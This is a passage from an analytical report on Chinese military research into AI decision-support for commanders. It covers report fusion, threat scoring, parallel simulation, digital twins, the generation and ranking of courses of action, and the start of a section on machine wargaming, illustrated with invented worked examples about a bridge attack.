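Chinese authors look to the United States. The Lancaster study examined 140 articles published between 1988 and 2022 whose titles contained the Chinese words for "intelligent" and "military". Ninety mention the United States, whose name appears more often than those of all other countries combined. The earliest article, from 1988, already discussed American decision-support systems and called for "some sense of urgency" in China. Interest then remained low until 2015. In 2017, Wang Li of CETC wrote that American plans threatened to widen the gap with potential opponents and that China "urgently needs to catch up".

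Mentions are a poor measure of copying, however. An author may cite an American program to criticize it, to justify a grant or to warn of a threat. Fifty of the articles do not mention the United States. Influences can also be mixed. At least six of Liu and colleagues' 17 references concern American programs or concepts, but the first is to Friedrich Engels's *Anti-Dühring*.

Chinese designs would share some similarities with Deep Green even without copying, because any army that wants planning software needs a way to assess the situation, produce options, test them and notice when events depart from the plan. It would be much stronger evidence of copying if a Chinese design also reproduced Deep Green's peculiarities, such as converting a spoken explanation and a hand-drawn sketch into a brigade plan. AlphaGo also influenced both the United States and China. *From Chess to Warfighting* (Hsieh,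 2021), a Taiwanese study, argues that AI's success in strategy games led both countries to study computer wargames as a route to decision aids.

The researchers may also have been imitating programs that were less capable than they believed. CSET found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI relative to open-source reporting, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. It compared their fears to the Cold War "missile gap", when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Deep Green's solicitation and budget documents could easily mislead a reader in this way, because they describe goals in confident language. Guo and colleagues avoided the most naive version of this mistake, since they discuss the shortcomings of Deep Green and similar systems. Some of the overestimates may also have been self-interested, because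 Chinese experts often used the gap with the United States to argue for more research funding.

On balance, the papers show that American work strongly influenced which problems Chinese researchers chose, but they offer weaker evidence that the researchers copied American solutions. Deep Green supplied a list of functions and a warning about machine understanding. Guo's team then took a method from AlphaGo, a civilian game program, and trained it on Chinese wargame data.

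### Chinese writing in 2026

Chinese researchers still draw examples from American practice, but they now also use evidence from actual wars. In October 2026, the *PLA Daily* published an article by Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu of the National Defense University's Joint Operations College. They open with a US Air Force experiment in Nevada that tested how well AI could process battlefield data and recommend actions. They then discuss systems from Ukraine, Russia, Israel, NATO, Japan and several European countries. They present Japan partly as a threat and warn about its plan for an "AI staff officer".

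The article ran in the newspaper's section on foreign militaries, so its choice of examples is weak evidence of how Chinese engineers work. But such articles do reach the technical literature. Liu and colleagues cite a 2022 *PLA Daily* article on intelligent command systems, apparently by the same two authors and a third.

Li and Ji's Ukrainian examples include Marichka, a decision-support system that Ukraine introduced in 2026 and that does work Deep Green initially left to people. It compares the forces on both sides, estimates potential losses and draws several courses of action on an interactive map. Li and Ji report that it has shortened planning for brigades and regiments, while commanders still decide on the objective, the timing and the use of forces.

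## Building and predicting the battlefield picture

Planning software needs a picture of the battlefield before it can propose anything. Other programs match incoming reports, combine them into a single map, infer what the enemy intends and predict how the situation will develop. An error at any step carries into the next, and an officer who sees only the final forecast may have no way to notice it.

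### Matching and fusing reports

Suppose a drone places an enemy company near the bridge, with a typical error of 100 meters. A radio intercept then locates a transmitter 400 meters from that position, with a typical error of 300 meters. (All figures in the bridge example are fictional.) The program must first decide whether both reports describe the same unit. Squaring the two errors, adding the squares and taking the square root gives a combined error of about 316 meters. The gap between the reports is only about 1.3 times the combined error, so one unit could easily have produced both.

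The program then fuses the two positions, usually weighting each report by the inverse square of its error. The drone's report counts nine times as much as the intercept, so the fused position is 40 meters from where the drone placed the company. The typical error falls to 95 meters.

That extra precision is worthless if the match is wrong. The enemy has two companies at the bridge and one at the ford, and the transmitter may belong to the other company at the bridge. If the program merges the two companies at the bridge, the map shows two enemy companies instead of three, and the brigade's twelve companies appear to outnumber the defenders six to one instead of four to one. The reverse mistake, splitting one company into two, could lead the commander to call off an attack that would have succeeded.

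An enemy can exploit this step through deception. In the Deep Green example, one sighting of trucks driving towards the ford raised the probability of an enemy move there from 25% to 73%. If a patrol reports the same trucks and the program treats the two reports as independent, the probability rises to 96%. But the trucks may be empty, and the second report doesn't rule that out. Software can allow for decoys only if its engineers estimate how often the enemy uses them, and a skilled enemy won't use them at the estimated rate.

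### From positions to intent

Situation assessment often starts by scoring how dangerous each target is. *Multi-time threat assessment based on dynamic grey principal component analysis* (Sun, Fang and Chen, 2021) uses measurements such as a target's speed, its angle of attack and how close its route will pass. Principal component analysis condenses overlapping measurements like these into fewer numbers.

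*Research on Agent-based Command Decision Simulation*, a 2017 conference paper by Cui, Chu and Li, scores an incoming aircraft by its type, its distance and direction from the command post, and its estimated arrival time. Each factor has a weight. The weights can decide the result, but the paper doesn't specify them. Cui, Chu and Li work at the Nanjing laboratory that Mao and colleagues place inside the 28th Institute.

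For example, suppose an unidentified aircraft scores 0.5 for type, 0.9 for distance, 1.0 for direction and 0.8 for arrival time, and the program labels anything above 0.7 a high threat. With equal weights, the aircraft scores 0.80 and gets the label. If type has 55% of the weight and the other factors have 15% each, it scores 0.68 and does not. The same aircraft can therefore be labeled differently depending on the weights, which engineers may have chosen years before the battle.

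A threat score also doesn't measure intent, since two companies with the same guns at the same distance would get the same score whatever they were planning. To distinguish them, a program has to analyze their behavior over time. Zhu, Ping and colleagues (2025) do this for ground targets in *Multi-target Behavior and Intent Prediction on the Ground Under Incomplete Perception Conditions*. Their model builds "threat fields", which relate targets' characteristics to their likely intent. It then feeds these fields and the targets' tracks into a gated recurrent unit, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps.

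The model reconstructs missing parts of a track. Its tools include particle filtering, which maintains many guesses about a target's position and gives more weight to those that fit later readings, and dynamic time warping, which can match tracks of similar shape even when the targets moved at different speeds. According to the abstract, the whole method made intent prediction significantly more accurate in experiments. This paper and the one by Sun and colleagues appeared in journals open to outside authors, so neither is evidence of what CETC is building.

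Chinese military researchers were working on missing data well before the current interest in AI. In *Threat assessment method based on time series forecast* (2014), Zhao, Wang and Yang of the naval aeronautical academy in Yantai used forecasts to fill in missing observations. They then used the completed data to set the parameters of a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that revises probabilities as a situation develops.

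Filling gaps can destroy information, however. An enemy company that stops transmitting may have lost its radio, or it may be keeping silent before an attack. A forecast based on its earlier behavior treats the silence as missing data and assumes that little has changed, so the headquarters could miss an important warning.

### Measuring the influence of a report

A headquarters with hundreds of sensors can't give every report equal attention, so engineers want to know which reports affect the outcome. Mao and colleagues try to measure this for their C4KISR system, which adds "kill" to the usual C4ISR. Because the system links weapons with sensors and headquarters in one chain, the team can estimate how much a radar reading contributes to a missile launch.

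Their central quantity is the "force of information influence" that one node in this chain exerts on another, which they model with information entropy. The abstract includes no formulas, but the standard formula for entropy is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of each possible situation, and H is the uncertainty in bits. H is zero when one possibility is certain and highest when all are equally likely. A simple way to measure a report's influence, which may differ from Mao and colleagues' definition, is to calculate how much uncertainty it removes:

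influence = H(before) − H(after)

Before the drone detected the trucks, the three possible futures at the bridge had probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%, or 1.35 bits of uncertainty. Afterwards the probabilities were 22%, 73% and 5%, or 1.04 bits. The sighting's influence is the difference, 0.31 bits.

Under this simple measure, a report scores higher when it makes the staff more confident, whether or not that confidence is justified. Empty trucks would also remove 0.31 bits of uncertainty, but the brigade would send its reserves to the wrong place. A true report can even have negative influence. If the staff are almost sure that the enemy will stay and a report lowers the odds to even, their uncertainty increases, although they now understand the situation better. Engineers can reduce the problem by averaging over everything a sensor might report, including its errors, but they then need to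 know how often the sensor is wrong.

Mao and colleagues use their own definition of influence and test their measure of it in a simulated air defense battle. They conclude that it can effectively evaluate how information passing through different nodes contributes to each task, though the abstract gives no figures. A simulation like this can show that the measure behaves sensibly when engineers know every link in the system, but not that it would identify the important reports in a real headquarters, where officers telephone each other and ignore some of what they receive. The team also suggests using the framework to design command systems and reconfigure them dynamically, which would need its own test.

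Researchers at RAND, an American research organization, had already tried to measure similar things. *Exploring Information Superiority*, written for a Pentagon working group, gives formulas for the quality of information and its influence on shared awareness. *Information Sharing Among Military Headquarters* has a section on measuring knowledge with entropy. Mao and colleagues extend the calculation to the weapon.

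The framework also treats decision-making as one node between intelligence processing and fire. That node could be a commander, a staff or a program, and the abstract doesn't distinguish between them.

### Simulation alongside the battle

The headquarters also needs to predict what will happen next. A conventional wargame model receives its data before the simulation starts and then runs without correction. In *Digital twin battlefield*, Xiong and Li (2025) contrast this with a model that also starts from historical data but is corrected with live data throughout the operation. They argue that existing combat models are slow to register changes in the situation and cannot update their physical models, which weakens both forecasts and decisions.

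In parallel simulation, a model runs alongside the real battle and incoming reports keep correcting it. The term comes from the "parallel systems" that Wang Fei-Yue of the Chinese Academy of Sciences proposed in 2004. In 2019, Chu Wei, Zhou Fang, Ding Ran and others published a method in the 28th Institute's journal for building such a simulation to predict battlefield behavior. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) cite it in *Research on digital twin for command and control system*.

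The same three researchers, all at the 28th Institute, had worked on part of the mechanism a year earlier. *Intelligence driven dynamic generation method for parallel simulation entity* (Zhou, Chu and Ding, 2018) describes a program meant to choose the right model for a unit about which the headquarters has incomplete information. The program has a library of model components, each with a standard description. It extracts features from live intelligence, applies rules about how battlefield units behave and selects the components that fit. A table records how the components exchange information, and the program updates the table and loads new components while the simulation is running.

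At the bridge, a column of vehicles moving at 30 kilometers per hour might match the rule for a mechanized company on the march. The program would then assemble a simulated company from components for movement, sensors and weapons. If a patrol later reported mortar fire from the column, the program could add a mortar without restarting. Zhou and colleagues tried their method on a joint operation in one region, but the abstract doesn't report how often the program chose the wrong model. It might well model an enemy unit as a supply convoy if the unit marched like one.

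Reports also have to correct the position of each simulated unit. A textbook method, which may differ from the institute's, is:

new estimate = forecast + K × (observation − forecast)

K is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the program gives the new report. If the simulation places the column 6 kilometers from the ford, the drone detects it 8 kilometers away, and K is 0.75, the program moves the column to 7.5 kilometers. A high K makes the picture vulnerable to false reports, while a low K leaves it out of date when the enemy changes course, so engineers can balance these risks but not remove both.

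Correcting the column's position may also leave a wrong assumption about its purpose unchanged. Suppose the program assumes the column is moving up to reinforce the ford, when it is actually retreating along the same road. Each report will bring the simulated column back to its real position, but the forecast will still show it stopping to fight at the ford.

Other Chinese military institutions took up parallel simulation for simpler purposes. In *Basic theoretical issues of equipment parallel simulation technology* (2017), Ge, Zhu and colleagues at the PLA's Ordnance Engineering College saw models that can't adapt as the main weakness of earlier simulation. They concentrated on predicting how long equipment will last, which is much easier than predicting an enemy who can change behavior to deceive. In *Study on The Theory and Technology of Parallel Training*, Dong, Guo and Wang of the Academy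 of Army Armored Force applied the idea to training, where they thought existing methods gave guidance too late.

Parallel simulation of whole battles still looks immature. *Digital Parallel Battlefield* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a review led by the Shanghai Electro-Mechanical Engineering Institute, reports that the field lacks a unified theory, that technical standards lag behind and that coordination across domains is inadequate. Without common standards, a navy's simulated ship might not work in an army's simulated battle.

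### Digital twins of command systems

Parallel simulation mainly models the battle, but Chen and colleagues want to model the command system as well. Their paper's byline lists all six authors at the 28th Institute. Zheng Shaoqiu is one of them, so Zheng's 2022 paper on the command technologies that intelligent operations require probably came from the institute too, though that wouldn't make it an official plan.

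A digital twin is a virtual copy of a real object that stays connected to it. Chen and colleagues distinguish it from three related ideas:

| Idea | Origin | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Modeling and simulation | 1940s | An abstract model, without strong real-time interaction with the real object |
| Digital twin | 2003 | A virtual model with a similar appearance and the same behavior |
| Parallel system | 2004 | A virtual system that helps explain a complex real one, without matching it part for part |
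| Cyber-physical system | 2006 | Control of a physical process, rather than a copy of it |

A digital twin of an aircraft reproduces its shape, materials, damage and aerodynamics, while a twin of a command system has to reproduce software, communication links and the behavior of the people in command. Chen and colleagues expect such a twin to be useful for planning, developing and operating a new system.

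The paper also proposes a maturity model, a scale of stages for judging how advanced a digital twin is, along with steps for development. The abstract doesn't list the levels. As an illustration, a simple scale might go from a twin that engineers update by hand, to one that live data updates automatically, to one that also sends changes back to the real system.

The last stage matters most for human control, because a twin that sends changes back to the headquarters helps to run it rather than only informing its officers. In their introduction, Chen and colleagues write that digital twins in general are meant to regulate the real object's behavior through real-time prediction, optimization, monitoring and control. This is a standard engineering definition, so it doesn't amount to a plan for software to regulate officers. But applying it to a headquarters raises a problem that twins of aircraft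 engines don't have, because the commander is part of the object.

The paper identifies four main problems: the reliability of the twin, its links with other systems, keeping the virtual and real systems synchronized, and "human subjective initiative" (主观能动性), a stock phrase of Chinese Marxism for people's ability to act on the world deliberately instead of merely reacting to it. This last problem complicates modeling because commanders are far less predictable than a wing under a given load. Two commanders can receive the same picture and make different decisions, and one commander may decide differently on another day.

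Cui and colleagues met the same difficulty. Tactical models were already in practical use, but they considered strategic and operational commanders extremely hard to simulate because decisions at those levels depend on the commander's knowledge, experience and personality. They also thought it difficult to build one general model for all commanders and command systems, because engineers have to write the decision rules for each system.

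The institute can treat initiative as a modeling problem without wanting to remove it, because a twin has to represent initiative to be accurate, even if its engineers want to protect commanders' freedom. The more practical risk is that a command system designed and tested with such twins might work best for predictable commanders, since a commander who follows the rules is easier to model than one who improvises.

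### How a prediction narrows the choice

In Cui and colleagues' simulation, the threat score leads directly to action. Enemy targets are "blue", as in PLA exercises, and once a blue target's threat reaches a set level, the rules require an interception. The paper lists these rules for a target that the simulated commander is already tracking:

| Target | Condition | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| High-threat aircraft | Missile attack not valid | Air interception |
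| High-threat ship | Torpedo attack not valid | Ship defense |
| High-threat aircraft or ship | Missile attack valid | Missile attack |
| High-threat aircraft or ship | Torpedo attack valid | Torpedo attack |

None of the listed rules leads to a radio call, a warning or a closer look. If the unidentified aircraft is an ally with a broken radio, labeling it "high threat" rules out the responses that might have revealed the mistake. The list is only a subset, and the paper doesn't explain how the program chooses when several rules apply at once. Taken literally, the last rule would allow a torpedo attack on an aircraft, though the check for a valid attack would presumably prevent it.

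This program simulates a commander for tactical experiments, doesn't fire real weapons, and lets a human commander intervene. It is therefore weak evidence of how the PLA would run an actual air defense battle, but it shows how a judgement about the situation can determine most of a decision before anyone compares plans.

A decision aid that only gives advice can have the same effect. If the brigade's software reports that the enemy is moving to the ford but leaves out the 73% probability, a planning program that uses the report might offer only ways to fight at the ford, and no plans for the enemy staying at the bridge or blowing it up.

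Requiring the commander's approval at the end would do little to restore the missing possibilities. The headquarters would have to see them earlier, with their probabilities and the reports they are based on, and ask for at least one plan that deals with an unlikely disaster. That takes time, which the software is supposed to save. The headquarters could manage this with three possible futures, but when a simulation produces 6,561, a person or the program has to choose which ones the commander sees.

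## Generating and ranking courses of action

Once a headquarters has judged the situation, the commander needs candidate plans to choose from. Chinese authors call a candidate an operational scheme (作战方案), roughly what Western staffs call a course of action. The schemes come before the commander's resolve and the detailed plan after. Qiu and colleagues follow this order in a sample answer for their command language model, where the steps of forming a resolve include analyzing the enemy, judging the situation and drawing up schemes. Software that generates or ranks schemes is therefore much closer to the commander's decision than software that later works out routes and fuel.

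### From a mission to a list of options

Engineers have to give a program the goal, the forces and the constraints in a form it can calculate with, because it can't do much with a sentence like "capture the bridge intact by dawn". In *Construction and Application of the Operational Plan Ontology Model*, Long, Zhao and Liu of the Dalian Naval Academy describe the traditional way of expressing plans as a bottleneck for decision aids. They built an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines the parts of a plan and how they relate, so that different programs can read the same plan. In a vocabulary like this, the bridge is an objective, each attacking company is a unit with a position and a speed, and "intact" is a condition that software can check.

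Encoding already involves tactical choices. An engineer could write the PLA's four-to-one guideline as a rule that every attack must obey. If the brigade attacks both places, it can satisfy the rule only by sending eight of its twelve companies against the two at the bridge and the other four against the one at the ford. The program would reject the commander's plan, which sends eight companies to the ford. If the engineer writes the guideline as a preference instead, the commander's plan loses some points but stays on the list.

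The next step is to generate options, and there are far too many to list. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of twelve companies can attack the bridge, cross at the ford or wait in reserve, and can start at any of four times. Each company then has twelve choices, which makes about 8.9 trillion possible schemes. A program that examined a million per second would need 103 days to get through them all.

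This is a problem for *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, in which the South Korean researchers Park, Shim and Kim (2026) claim that current AI can generate all possible courses of action if it has data on routes, enemy positions and friendly forces. They may mean all the broad approaches, such as a frontal attack or a crossing upstream, but then someone has to decide how different two courses of action must be to count as separate approaches.

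The program also checks whether each scheme is feasible, rejecting those in which a company has to be in two places at once or a gun can't reach its target. Suppose the march to the ford takes 90 minutes, the companies cross one at a time in 15 minutes each, and the final approach takes 30 minutes. Eight companies then need four hours, so they can't leave at three and attack at six. The check can't account for obstacles missing from its data, such as mines that a drone finds only after the march has begun.

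### Scoring a fixed list

Jiao and colleagues divide the methods for recommending schemes into four families. The last column of the table shows where they think each works best.

| Family | Typical input | Typical output | Best conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional scoring | A fixed list of schemes, with criteria and weights | A ranking | Static problems with clear relationships and a complete set of criteria |
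| Search | A goal, constraints and a way to score any scheme | New schemes | Static problems without uncertainty |
| Reasoning | Rules, past cases or a knowledge graph | A matching or adapted scheme | Fairly complete rules and enough samples |
| Learning | Many examples, or a simulator | A score or a scheme | Fast-changing problems with clear rules and ample, complete data |

Traditional scoring is the easiest to follow. The staff rate each scheme on several criteria, and the program multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results. With only two criteria, the formula could be:

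S = w × speed + (1 − w) × force preservation

Plan A, a frontal attack on the bridge, scores 0.9 for speed and 0.4 for preserving the force. Plan B, a crossing at the ford, scores 0.6 for speed and 0.8 for preserving the force.

| Weight on speed (w) | Plan A | Plan B | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 | B |
| about 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Tie |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.66 | A |

Neither plan changes between the rows. Plan A's total is 0.4 + 0.5w and plan B's is 0.8 − 0.2w, so the ranking flips near w = 0.57, where the totals are equal. Whoever sets the weight therefore makes part of the decision. An engineer who fixes it at 0.7 during development has in effect advised a future commander to attack head-on, and the commander might see only that plan A came first.

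Letting the commander adjust w would help, but other choices would stay hidden, such as how to convert hours into a speed score. Suppose plan A takes three hours, plan B takes six, and the scale runs from 1 for two hours down to 0 for twelve hours. This gives the scores of 0.9 and 0.6 used above. If the scale reaches 0 at 22 hours instead, the speed scores become 0.95 and 0.8, and plan B wins even at w = 0.7, by 0.800 to 0.785.

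In *Combat plans recommendation method considering relativity and diversity under uncertain information*, Xu, Gong and colleagues (2022) set the weights of eight attributes by combining the best-worst method with rough set theory. In the best-worst method, experts choose the most and least important attributes and compare all the others with those two on a scale from one to nine. Rough set theory can express disagreement among the experts as a range. Out of a total weight of 1, the ability to transmit information received 0.348, more than twice as much as strike precision (0.080) and speed of movement (0.071) together. None of the eight attributes directly measures expected losses or the chance of success. The weights presumably belong to one worked case, but a commander who saw only the final ranking wouldn't know what they were or which attributes had been considered.

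PLA officers still work on this kind of scoring. *Optimization of operational plans based on BWM-QFD method* (Yin, Peng and Fang, 2025), from the Army Command College in Nanjing and PLA Unit 66242, combines the best-worst method with the "house of quality", a chart that product designers use to connect customers' wishes with technical features. Here, the chart connects the requirements a plan must meet with measures of capability.

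The choice of scoring formula also affects how plans rank. Wang, Dou and colleagues (2025) at the National University of Defense Technology compare six scoring methods in *Review on intelligent decision in the military system of systems engineering research*. One of them, TOPSIS, constructs an ideal plan from the best score on each criterion and a worst-case plan from the lowest scores. It then ranks plans higher if they are close to the ideal and far from the worst case. They call TOPSIS simple and intuitive, and recommend it when all the scores are known.

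A staff officer could also change the TOPSIS recommendation just by adding a bad plan to the list. With w = 0.55 and the original scores, TOPSIS ranks plan B above plan A, 0.52 to 0.48. If the officer adds plan C, which scores 0.1 for speed and 0.5 for preserving the force, A ranks above B, 0.71 to 0.67. Plan C is worse than B on both criteria, but it lowers the worst case for speed, which makes A look better by comparison.

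Jiao and colleagues consider traditional methods easy to understand because every step of the calculation is visible. They mainly object that these methods rely too much on assumptions and experts, and seldom show how the parts of a scheme affect each other. For example, guns that support a river crossing can't also fire at a bridge. People have to write the formulas, which becomes difficult when the relationships are complex. Scoring also can't recommend an option, such as crossing at a ford, that nobody has listed.

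### Searching for new schemes

Search methods can find a scheme, such as crossing a river at a ford, on their own. They start with one or more schemes, change them, score the results and keep those that score well. A genetic algorithm, for example, combines parts of two good schemes, makes random changes and repeats the process for many generations.

A simple search can easily get stuck. Suppose the program starts with all twelve companies attacking the bridge, which scores 0.60. Moving one company to the ford lowers the score to 0.55, because one company can't force a crossing alone. Moving eight would raise it to 0.78. A program that moves one company at a time and accepts only improvements will never find that plan.

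Simulated annealing deals with this by sometimes accepting a worse scheme, with probability e^(−loss/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. For the loss of 0.05 here, the program accepts the change 37% of the time at T = 0.05 and less than 1% of the time at T = 0.01. It therefore explores widely at first and later rarely accepts worse schemes. It may still miss the best scheme, and two runs may end with different recommendations.

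Jiao and colleagues describe search methods in general as fast, widely applicable and good at handling constraints, but say they produce approximate solutions of inconsistent quality and have trouble with uncertainty and changing situations. Many of the studies they cite concern weapon-target assignment (deciding which weapon should fire at which target), a much narrower problem than planning an operation. The 28th Institute's journal has published similar work, including the fire-planning paper that uses Monte Carlo tree search.

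In some studies, a program searches for schemes that do well on two goals at once. It can keep every scheme that no other scheme beats on both. In the bridge example, it would keep plans A and B and discard plan C. Nobody has to choose w beforehand, so the commander can see the trade-off between speed and losses directly. With six or seven goals, however, almost every scheme beats each of the others on at least one goal, and the list becomes too long to be useful.

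### Rules, past cases and knowledge graphs

Case-based reasoning plans a new operation by adapting a similar past one, as a staff officer might. To plan a river crossing, a program might retrieve an exercise in which a brigade crossed a river at night, then substitute the new places and units. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2011), at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University, applied the method to missile defense in *The Generation Technology of Anti-missile Battle Scheme Based on CBR*. The method has five main tasks: describing past battles in a standard form, indexing them, finding the closest match, adjusting it to the new situation and learning from the result.

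The adjustment is probably the hardest part. If the brigade in the old exercise had two bridging companies and the current brigade has none, the plan needs more than new names on the map.

Rules are another way to supply knowledge. For example, if an objective is behind a river and a ford is within ten kilometers, a rule might tell the program to propose crossing at the ford. A Chinese patent application, *Task scheme generation system based on situation assessment*, describes a system that converts the mission and the main features of the situation into a formal problem, then uses a library of rules and one of cases to produce a scheme. The abstract doesn't clearly identify the applicant, so the application isn't evidence of CETC's plans.

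Matching also depends on vocabulary, because one officer may write "river crossing" where another writes "forced passage of a water obstacle". A knowledge graph stores things and the relations between them, so a program can use it to recognize that both phrases refer to the same kind of operation. Jiao and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Liang, Deng and Mao that uses a military knowledge graph to match prepared plans by meaning.

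Some reasoning methods can also represent ignorance. In Dempster-Shafer theory, the staff might assign 50% of their belief to the enemy staying at the bridge, 20% to a move to the ford and 30% to "don't know". The support for staying is then between 50% and 80%. A single probability would not show how much the staff don't know. Two of the works that Jiao and colleagues cite, both from Northeastern University in Shenyang, use this theory to choose schemes when information is incomplete.

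Jiao and colleagues describe reasoning methods as flexible, efficient and able to handle uncertainty. However, writing the rules takes much labor and expertise, poor rules produce poor schemes, and the methods need enough samples to work well. Their bibliography includes work on matching emergency plans to coal-mine floods, motorway accidents and problems at transport hubs, all of which happen often enough to leave useful records. The need for samples is a serious problem for the PLA, which has little recent combat experience and would probably have to take most of its cases from exercises. A program trained on river crossings from exercises would learn which crossings the umpires approved, and these may differ from the ones that would succeed in war.

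### Learning which schemes work

Learning methods use many examples to infer how a situation and a course of action lead to an outcome. A neural network might receive the positions of both sides and a proposed course of action, predict the result, and adjust its parameters when the prediction is wrong. After enough examples, it can score a new course of action almost immediately. Other networks generate courses of action instead of scoring them. The examples can come from historical records, exercises or wargames that software plays against itself.

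People still choose the examples and define success when a program learns, so Jiao and colleagues are only partly right that learning reduces the influence of human assumptions and subjective judgement. Suppose engineers train a program with reinforcement learning, giving it one point for capturing a bridge and subtracting 0.1 for each company it loses. Training would then favor capturing the bridge and losing nine of twelve companies over giving up the bridge and losing none. Those two numbers serve the same purpose as w in the scoring formula, but they are much harder for a commander to find or change after training.

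This family of methods also has a flexible structure, can represent complex relationships, and could automate the whole recommendation. But training is slow, needs ample and complete data, and depends heavily on computing power. Several of the studies that Jiao and colleagues cite use real-time strategy games such as *StarCraft*. A game has fixed rules, and researchers can play it as often as they like, so success there doesn't show that the same method would work with the records available to an army.

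None of the four families of methods fits a real battle well. By Jiao and colleagues' criteria, scoring and search are best for static problems, while reasoning needs fairly complete rules and enough samples. Learning suits a fast-changing situation, but only with clear rules and plenty of complete data. The brigade facing mines at the ford is in a fast-changing situation with very little data. Engineers can combine methods, for example by using search to generate schemes and a neural network to score them, but they would still need reliable examples to train the network.

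### Choosing what the commander sees

A program that has scored thousands of schemes must choose a few to show the commander. If it picks the top three, they may be nearly identical. Xu and colleagues try to avoid this by balancing each scheme's relevance to the mission against the diversity of the recommendations.

A common formula from document search shows how such a balance can work, though theirs may differ. The program picks the highest-scoring scheme first. It then gives each remaining scheme a new score:

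new score = 0.7 × relevance − 0.3 × similarity to a scheme already chosen

Suppose the first choice is a frontal attack. A second frontal attack has a relevance of 0.79 and a similarity to the first of 0.9, so its new score is 0.28. The ford has a relevance of 0.70 but a similarity of only 0.2, so its new score is 0.43 and the program shows it next.

This is a fairly easy way to guard against the software offering three versions of the same attack. But somebody again has to set the numbers, and a program can measure only the kinds of difference its engineers encoded, so it might treat two frontal attacks as very different because they use different radio frequencies.

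### CETC's published work

The clearest sign of CETC research on recommending whole plans is Shi Xin's 2020 thesis, written at the group's electronics research academy in Beijing. Its Chinese title translates roughly as "Research on and implementation of key technologies for an intelligent recommendation system for joint operation plans". "Joint" means that several services fight together, so the subject is much broader than assigning guns to targets. The word "implementation" suggests that Shi built at least some working software, but neither the title nor the public citations of the thesis show whether it was a complete system, what data it used or whether any officers tested it.

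A thesis is also weak evidence of what the PLA is buying. A student may choose a subject because it interests a supervisor, and an institute may never turn the result into a product. The thesis does show that by 2020 someone at CETC thought of the problem as one of recommendation, a more modest aim than writing the whole plan. The software would select plans and present them for someone else to choose from.

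Other researchers know of the work. Xu and colleagues cite it as the first reference in their paper, which the Beijing Institute of Technology lists among its publications, and Jiao and colleagues cite it among their first five. However, citations are a poor guide to influence because authors don't always read what they cite. For example, the third reference in a 2025 review of mission-planning methods by Wang Zhaochen and colleagues is *DeepGreen*, a paper about Green's functions, which are a tool for solving differential equations. It appears between two papers on generating combat plans, so the reviewers probably mistook it for a paper on DARPA's planning program, Deep Green.

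Little openly identifiable work from the 28th Institute covers generating whole schemes. The 2019 knowledge-graph paper may be relevant, but the citation gives no employer for Liang, Deng or Mao, so it can't be counted as the institute's work. The institute's journal did publish *Design of Battle Management System Based on Workflow Engine*, the proposal by Yang and colleagues for faster attacks on moving targets. A workflow engine runs steps in a set order, starting each one when the previous one finishes. The proposed system would also allocate equipment, but its main contribution is to connect sensing, deciding, striking and assessing in a closed cycle. The abstract reports no data or user trials.

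Other parts of the defense industry, outside CETC, have used the same technique for planning. In *Research on Collaborative Networked Operation Plan Generation Process Model*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2017) at the North Automatic Control Technology Institute in Taiyuan found that the software modules used in tactical planning had trouble working together, and designed a lightweight workflow engine to coordinate them. Plan "generation" in a title can therefore mean passing a draft from one program to another, without any AI devising a maneuver.

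Given the secrecy reviews that every article has to pass, the scarcity of papers doesn't show whether the 28th Institute has a planning program.

### Problems that every army shares

Researchers outside China also find this difficult. Park and colleagues divide planning into mission analysis and the development, analysis and selection of options, and would rank options by probability of success, expected damage and reliability. They propose an architecture but leave testing to future work. Park is a lieutenant colonel in South Korea's defense ministry, so the proposal is informed by knowledge of what armies want.

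Park and colleagues consider mission analysis the stage that needs the most precision, because a misunderstanding there leads to flawed options. For example, if the mission is to capture a bridge intact and the software overlooks the word "intact", it may recommend shelling the bridge, even if every later calculation is correct. The other challenges they list are data availability, model validation and robustness under uncertainty. They also want the system to explain how it reached each prediction, and they insist that commanders keep the final authority. Wang Zhaochen and colleagues report similar weaknesses in the methods they reviewed: dependence on data, limited credibility and difficulty adapting to change. Wang and colleagues also consider insufficient autonomy in decision-making a weakness, whereas Park and colleagues think the right goal for now is to build systems that assist commanders.

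The South Korean design analyzes options by testing several friendly plans against only the most likely enemy plan, which could cause trouble in any army. Suppose the enemy has a 73% chance of moving to the ford, a 22% chance of staying at the bridge and a 5% chance of blowing it up. A frontal attack succeeds 80% of the time if the enemy moves but only 20% if the enemy stays. A more cautious plan succeeds 70% of the time if the enemy moves and 75% if the enemy stays. Both plans fail if the enemy blows up the bridge. The frontal attack is ten percentage points better against the most likely enemy plan, but the cautious plan has a better chance of success across all three possibilities, 68% against 63%.

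## Wargames played by machines

In machine wargaming, software plays one or more sides of a wargame, either to test plans or to learn to play better. To compare a frontal attack with a more cautious plan, a planning program needs each plan's success rate. The PLA has few recent battles from which to calculate these rates, so researchers use simulated ones.

### How a program learns to play

Suppose engineers turn the attack on the bridge into a computer wargame. (The figures are again invented.) The *state* of the game is everything that is true at one moment, including the position, strength and ammunition of every company on both sides. The program receives only part of this information. It has the positions of its own twelve companies, but an enemy company appears on its map only when one of those twelve has a clear line of sight to it. Storing earlier sightings helps the program account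 for an enemy company that has since driven behind a hill.

At each step the program chooses from the legal moves. A company might advance, fire at a target in view or wait, and the game software blocks anything the rules forbid, such as firing without ammunition. As in the earlier example, the program receives a reward of 1 point for capturing the bridge and minus 0.1 for each company lost.

In reinforcement learning, the program plays many games and adjusts its play to increase its average reward. The usual objective is to find the policy π that maximizes:

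J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], summed from t = 0 to t = T

The policy π gives the probability that the program makes each legal move after a particular history of observations. The reward at step t is rₜ, and T is the last step of the game. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. E is the average over all the games that could follow, depending on the dice and the opponent's choices. J(π) is the expected total discounted reward when the program follows π.

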